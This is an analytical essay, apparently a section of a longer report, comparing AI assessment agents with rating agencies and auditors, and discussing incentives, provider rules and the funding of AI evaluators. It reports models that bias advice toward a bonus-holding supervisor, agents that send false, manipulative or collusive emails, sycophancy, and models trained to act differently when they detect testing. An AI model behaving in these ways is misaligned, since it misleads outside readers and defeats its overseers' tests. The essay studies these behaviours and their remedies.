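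In an experiment by So and Imas, every model received the same evidence and was told to be objective. The only difference was whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside audit firm. Across 5,757 trials with eight models, those reporting to the chief executive recommended research and marketing cuts that were 8.1 percentage points deeper when the bonus was at stake. For those reporting to the auditor, the cuts were 4.3 points deeper.

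The 3.8-point difference is the estimated effect of the reporting line, or about $2,900 on a $75,000 research budget. It was borderline significant (p = 0.065, one-sided), although the contrast with the board and auditor groups combined was clearer, at 4.2 points (p = 0.027). There was no such pattern in the equipment decision, which couldn't affect the bonus.

Five of the eight models cut significantly deeper for a chief executive whose bonus was at stake, while the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the eight to include some they expected to respond and some they didn't, so five in eight is not an estimate of how common the problem is. All eight were well behind the best models available when the study appeared in November 2026. Imas works at Google DeepMind, whose model was one of the three that showed no effect, but the main data are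 public.

A follow-up with four models makes loyalty a more convincing explanation. The prospect of winning a bonus deepened the models' research cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to their supervisor and by 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive. In a further experiment, So and Imas stated the long-term cost of cutting research and found an effect of 7.8 points. But they had excluded one model after it gave an extreme result in the opposite direction, and including it reduces the estimate to 4.2 points.

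So and Imas also tried two ways to reduce the bias. Asking the model to identify conflicts of interest before giving advice reduced its response to the bonus by about a quarter, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no reduction. Telling the model that this bonus was a conflict and must not influence its recommendation reduced the response by 81%. The second approach requires someone who knows about the conflict and wants to remove it, but the principal who stands to gain often writes the instructions.

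Another remedy is to avoid telling the model who is paying for its opinion. An assessment service could remove the client's identity and interests from the request, though the documents might still reveal them. Audit firms can't use this remedy because an auditor always knows which company hired the firm.

Agents also make false statements when dealing with each other. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending businesses in a simulation. They classified 12.6% as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening, and about two-thirds of those contained false factual claims. The agents' recorded reasoning rarely confirmed an intent to mislead, and many of the false claims concerned payments that the agents could have checked.

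### Shopping by asking again

An issuer that wants another rating has to approach another agency and open its books again. A client who dislikes a model's assessment can ask the same question again within seconds, at almost no cost, and will often get a somewhat different answer. The client can then publish the most flattering answer, and readers cannot tell from it that there were others.

Answers from one model share many of their errors, which limits the gain. If a model misunderstands fire regulations, it will probably misunderstand them every time. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the bias from picking the best answer is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

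| Answers sought | Average error of the best, independent errors | Average error of the best, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations of a single answer's error. Asking one model 14 times and keeping the best answer would produce about as much bias as choosing the best rating from three independent agencies, and it might take only a few minutes. If the manufacturer needed a result one standard deviation better than it deserved, the best of 20 answers would have about a 47% chance of being good enough, compared with 16% for a single answer.

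The correlation of 0.75 is only an illustration. The real figure will depend on the model and the question, and it will fall if the client rewords the request or tries models from several providers. A client who does both could get results much closer to those in the column for independent errors.

Cheap AI answers also help outsiders. A bank could run the same documents through the same model itself, or insist on the average of 20 answers, whereas few investors could afford to commission 20 ratings of one bond. Averaging removes the bias from picking the best answer, but not the errors that all the answers share. The client can still edit the file between attempts to leave out whatever lowered the score, so the bank also needs some assurance that the file is complete.

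### Catering without a threat

When a rating agency relaxes its standards, it does so to earn fees, but an AI model earns nothing and has no career to protect, so any pressure to please clients must come through the company that provides it.

Training is one way an AI agent could come to favour its principals. Providers train models partly on judgements of which answers are better, made by users or by people standing in for them. Outsiders who later rely on the work, such as a bank reading a loan file, don't rate it. Several studies cited by So and Imas found that models adjusted their answers to what the user seemed to want, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If training rewards answers that please whoever asked, the model may favour its principals in general, even when no client threatens to leave. That would be closer to the sincere bias that Moore and colleagues described in auditors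 than to a calculated decision to inflate a rating.

Clients can weaken AI agents' duties to outsiders by keeping lenient models and dropping strict ones, as companies can with auditors, even if no provider set out to build a lenient model.

A large AI provider should have less reason than a rating agency to bend its standards for any one client, because few clients can matter as much to it as a big mortgage arranger did to S&P. But a small bias in a popular model affects every assessment the model writes, whereas a lenient audit partner affects at most a few dozen companies.

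OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), these rules include a commitment to train models for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This commitment protects users from OpenAI's commercial interests but does little for a bank that needs protection from the user.

### Whether bias would come to light sooner

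A tester can catch a biased model in an afternoon, whereas a generous bond rating can look sound for ten years. So and Imas suggest giving a model the same task several times, varying only whether its principal would gain from a particular answer, and measuring how much the recommendation changes. Like the repeat readings in Gujarat, this test compares a judgement with one made under different incentives, and testers can repeat it after every update.

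Small biases still take large samples to detect. A tester would need about 36,000 pitches from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misrepresentation from 2.28% to 2.60% at the usual 5% significance level. Generating that many is feasible, and another model could check them, as in El and Zou's study. Researchers who study credit ratings can't do this and must wait for borrowers to default.

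In the inflation condition, quick tests raise the chance of discovery and shorten the delay, and both changes make honesty more profitable. But the provider loses business only if outsiders see the results and know which model wrote the document they are reading. Someone reading a product description seldom knows that, and so can't blame the provider for a false claim. Logs of the agent's instructions and of the answers the client discarded would be better evidence than investors had about mortgage ratings in 2007. However, the logs belong to the client and the provider, and may be as hard for outsiders to obtain as a private letter rating.

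A model might also behave well only in tests. In a 2024 study cited by So and Imas, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to act differently depending on the context they detected. Testers would therefore need cases that look like ordinary work, or access to a random sample of real logs.

### What providers ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models ranks ethics above helpfulness. It sets firm rules only for some high-stakes behaviours "in which Claude should never engage", and otherwise relies mostly on the model's judgement. According to Lawfare, the constitution's values override any other instruction from the company or a user. A client therefore shouldn't be able to make Claude mislead a lender just by insisting. The ranking helps less with harder cases, such as how much information an agent should volunteer to the other side in a negotiation.

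OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) mentions outsiders more directly. A model interpreting its instructions should consider the likely preferences of "stakeholders (including developers, users, third parties, and OpenAI)". It should also favour methods that are "minimally disruptive" to both the user and non-users. The spec lists deception among the high-risk activities that are "always prohibited unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions".

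OpenAI describes truthfulness as a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction, which keeps the change "transparent and legible". The client is one of the people who can give that instruction. Whoever gives it knows about the change, but the person who later reads the document can't see it. The rules that no client can override are meant to stop models from breaking the law, which should rule out plain fraud, but a document can mislead without being fraudulent.

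OpenAI also tells its models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by whistleblowing. This makes sense because a model sees only part of a situation and could accuse someone wrongly. But it leaves the model with less power than an auditor. A listed company can't simply ignore an auditor's refusal to give a clean opinion, whereas a client can end the session when a model refuses, and nobody else will know.

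These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list later changes up to August 2026, which mostly concern teenagers and the handling of false premises. None of the listed changes adds a rule on third parties. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

### Whether strict rules survive competition

A client whose model refuses a request can try another provider's model, or download an open model and train it to comply. Changing models is much easier than changing auditors, and may require only a small edit to the client's software. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models restrict their own users, trusting that those that go too far "will be less competitive in an open market". A provider that restricts its clients for the sake of outsiders could lose business in the same way.

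In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi argues that a provider should want its own model to avoid harm whatever others release. He disagrees with people who think a provider's rules are pointless because models that will comply with harmful requests are available anyway, and he doubts that open models are as capable as rumoured. His argument gives a provider a good reason to keep its rules, but it doesn't help a bank whose borrower has switched to another model, and writing a flattering loan file probably doesn't take the most capable model.

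The history of ratings suggests that strict rules could last where the people relying on an assessment value strictness. S&P won business from insurers by grading them more strictly, because the insurers' customers valued a tougher grade. Borrowers would likewise have a reason to use a strict model if banks accepted assessments only from certain models and could confirm which model had written each one. But a client who needs a document only to satisfy a formality will probably choose the more lenient model, as the precedents of BF Borgers and New York's emissions garages suggest.

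### Legal duties or providers' rules

The main advantage of a legal duty is that a client can't escape it by changing models. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act already bans deceptive commercial practices, and El and Zou think it could cover some of the pitches in their experiment. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The simplest rule would make the seller liable for such a claim whether an employee or a model wrote it. The seller is easy to find, knows what the product is made of and keeps the profit.

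The Australian judgment against S&P offers a useful pattern for assessments that a company sells as independent, in which claims are limited and depend on whether the work was competent. A court could apply the same test to an assessment company, which chooses the model, writes the instructions and can test the results before selling them.

The argument against legal duties is that they work slowly and can have side effects. Few people will sue over something as small as a watch case. After Congress made rating agencies easier to sue, their ratings became lower without becoming more accurate. AI providers that feared being sued by any reader might make their models hedge every sentence or refuse to assess small borrowers. Blame would also be hard to divide if the client supplied false data to an agent that one company had built on another company's model. If the client had modified an open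 model itself, there might be no provider to sue.

A provider's rules can prevent a false statement before anyone relies on it. They apply in every country where the provider offers the model, and they protect people whose losses are too small for a lawsuit. The provider can revise them within months. But the provider earns its money from the clients the rules restrain, and outsiders have no say if it relaxes the rules.

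For agents that openly sell or bargain, a ban on deception backed by honest defaults from providers is probably enough, because the people dealing with them know to be careful. The same safeguard is weaker for assessments, because readers are less wary of them. For assessments, the evidence from Gujarat suggests that someone other than the client should choose the model, write the question and keep the log. A client that controls all three can get a misleading assessment even from an honest model.

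### Developers that pay their own evaluators

AI developers also pay to be evaluated. Before releasing a new model, some let outside organisations test, for example, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or whether it tends to deceive people. Governments, business customers and the public rely on the results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that these evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and from the developers. It warns that auditing may decline into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge. It says this happened in financial auditing before 2008, although the rating agencies are a better example.

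Evaluators also depend on developers for access. A developer usually takes part voluntarily, negotiates a confidential contract, and can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator that writes a harsh report may not get to test the next model, so even one that takes no fee has a reason to soften its conclusions. Changing who pays would therefore solve only part of the problem.

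Outsiders have had little information about how evaluators of AI systems are chosen and paid. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, some by developers and some by outside organisations, on how fully they explained nine aspects of the work. The selection and payment of evaluators scored lowest, averaging 0.15 points out of 2, and 17 reports gave no information about it. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, so practice may have improved since. The scores measure disclosure and don't show that money or access changed any finding.

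Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, large business customers and a levy on the industry. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any single arrangement because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

An insurer that covers a developer's liabilities has good reason to want an accurate audit, because it must pay if it underestimates the risk. This gives it a better incentive than the life insurers that benefited from generous private ratings. But the insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit. The worst AI accidents could cost far more than any policy covers, so an insurer could accept an audit that barely examined them.

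A pool run by a regulator would be closer to the Gujarat system, especially if the regulator also assigned the evaluators. One obstacle is that evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues put the staff of METR, one of the best known, at 21 to 50 and that of Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialise, so a regulator seeking expertise in deception or biological risks might have only one or two to choose from. The shortage makes it harder for developers to shop around, but it also leaves each evaluator dependent on a few developers. An evaluator with five equally important clients would lose a fifth of its work if it offended one of them.

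Brundage and colleagues also want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, and standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, and the evidence from finance gives that idea some support. A second team can often check an evaluator's work by repeating a technical test on the same model. But developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

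Outside evaluation is becoming less voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, though nobody has to sign. Illinois went further with a law signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Making audits compulsory should strengthen auditors' position, because developers can no longer go without one. But developers that choose and pay their own auditors could still shop among them, as listed companies do, and the new demand could attract firms that offer the required certificate with as little scrutiny as possible.
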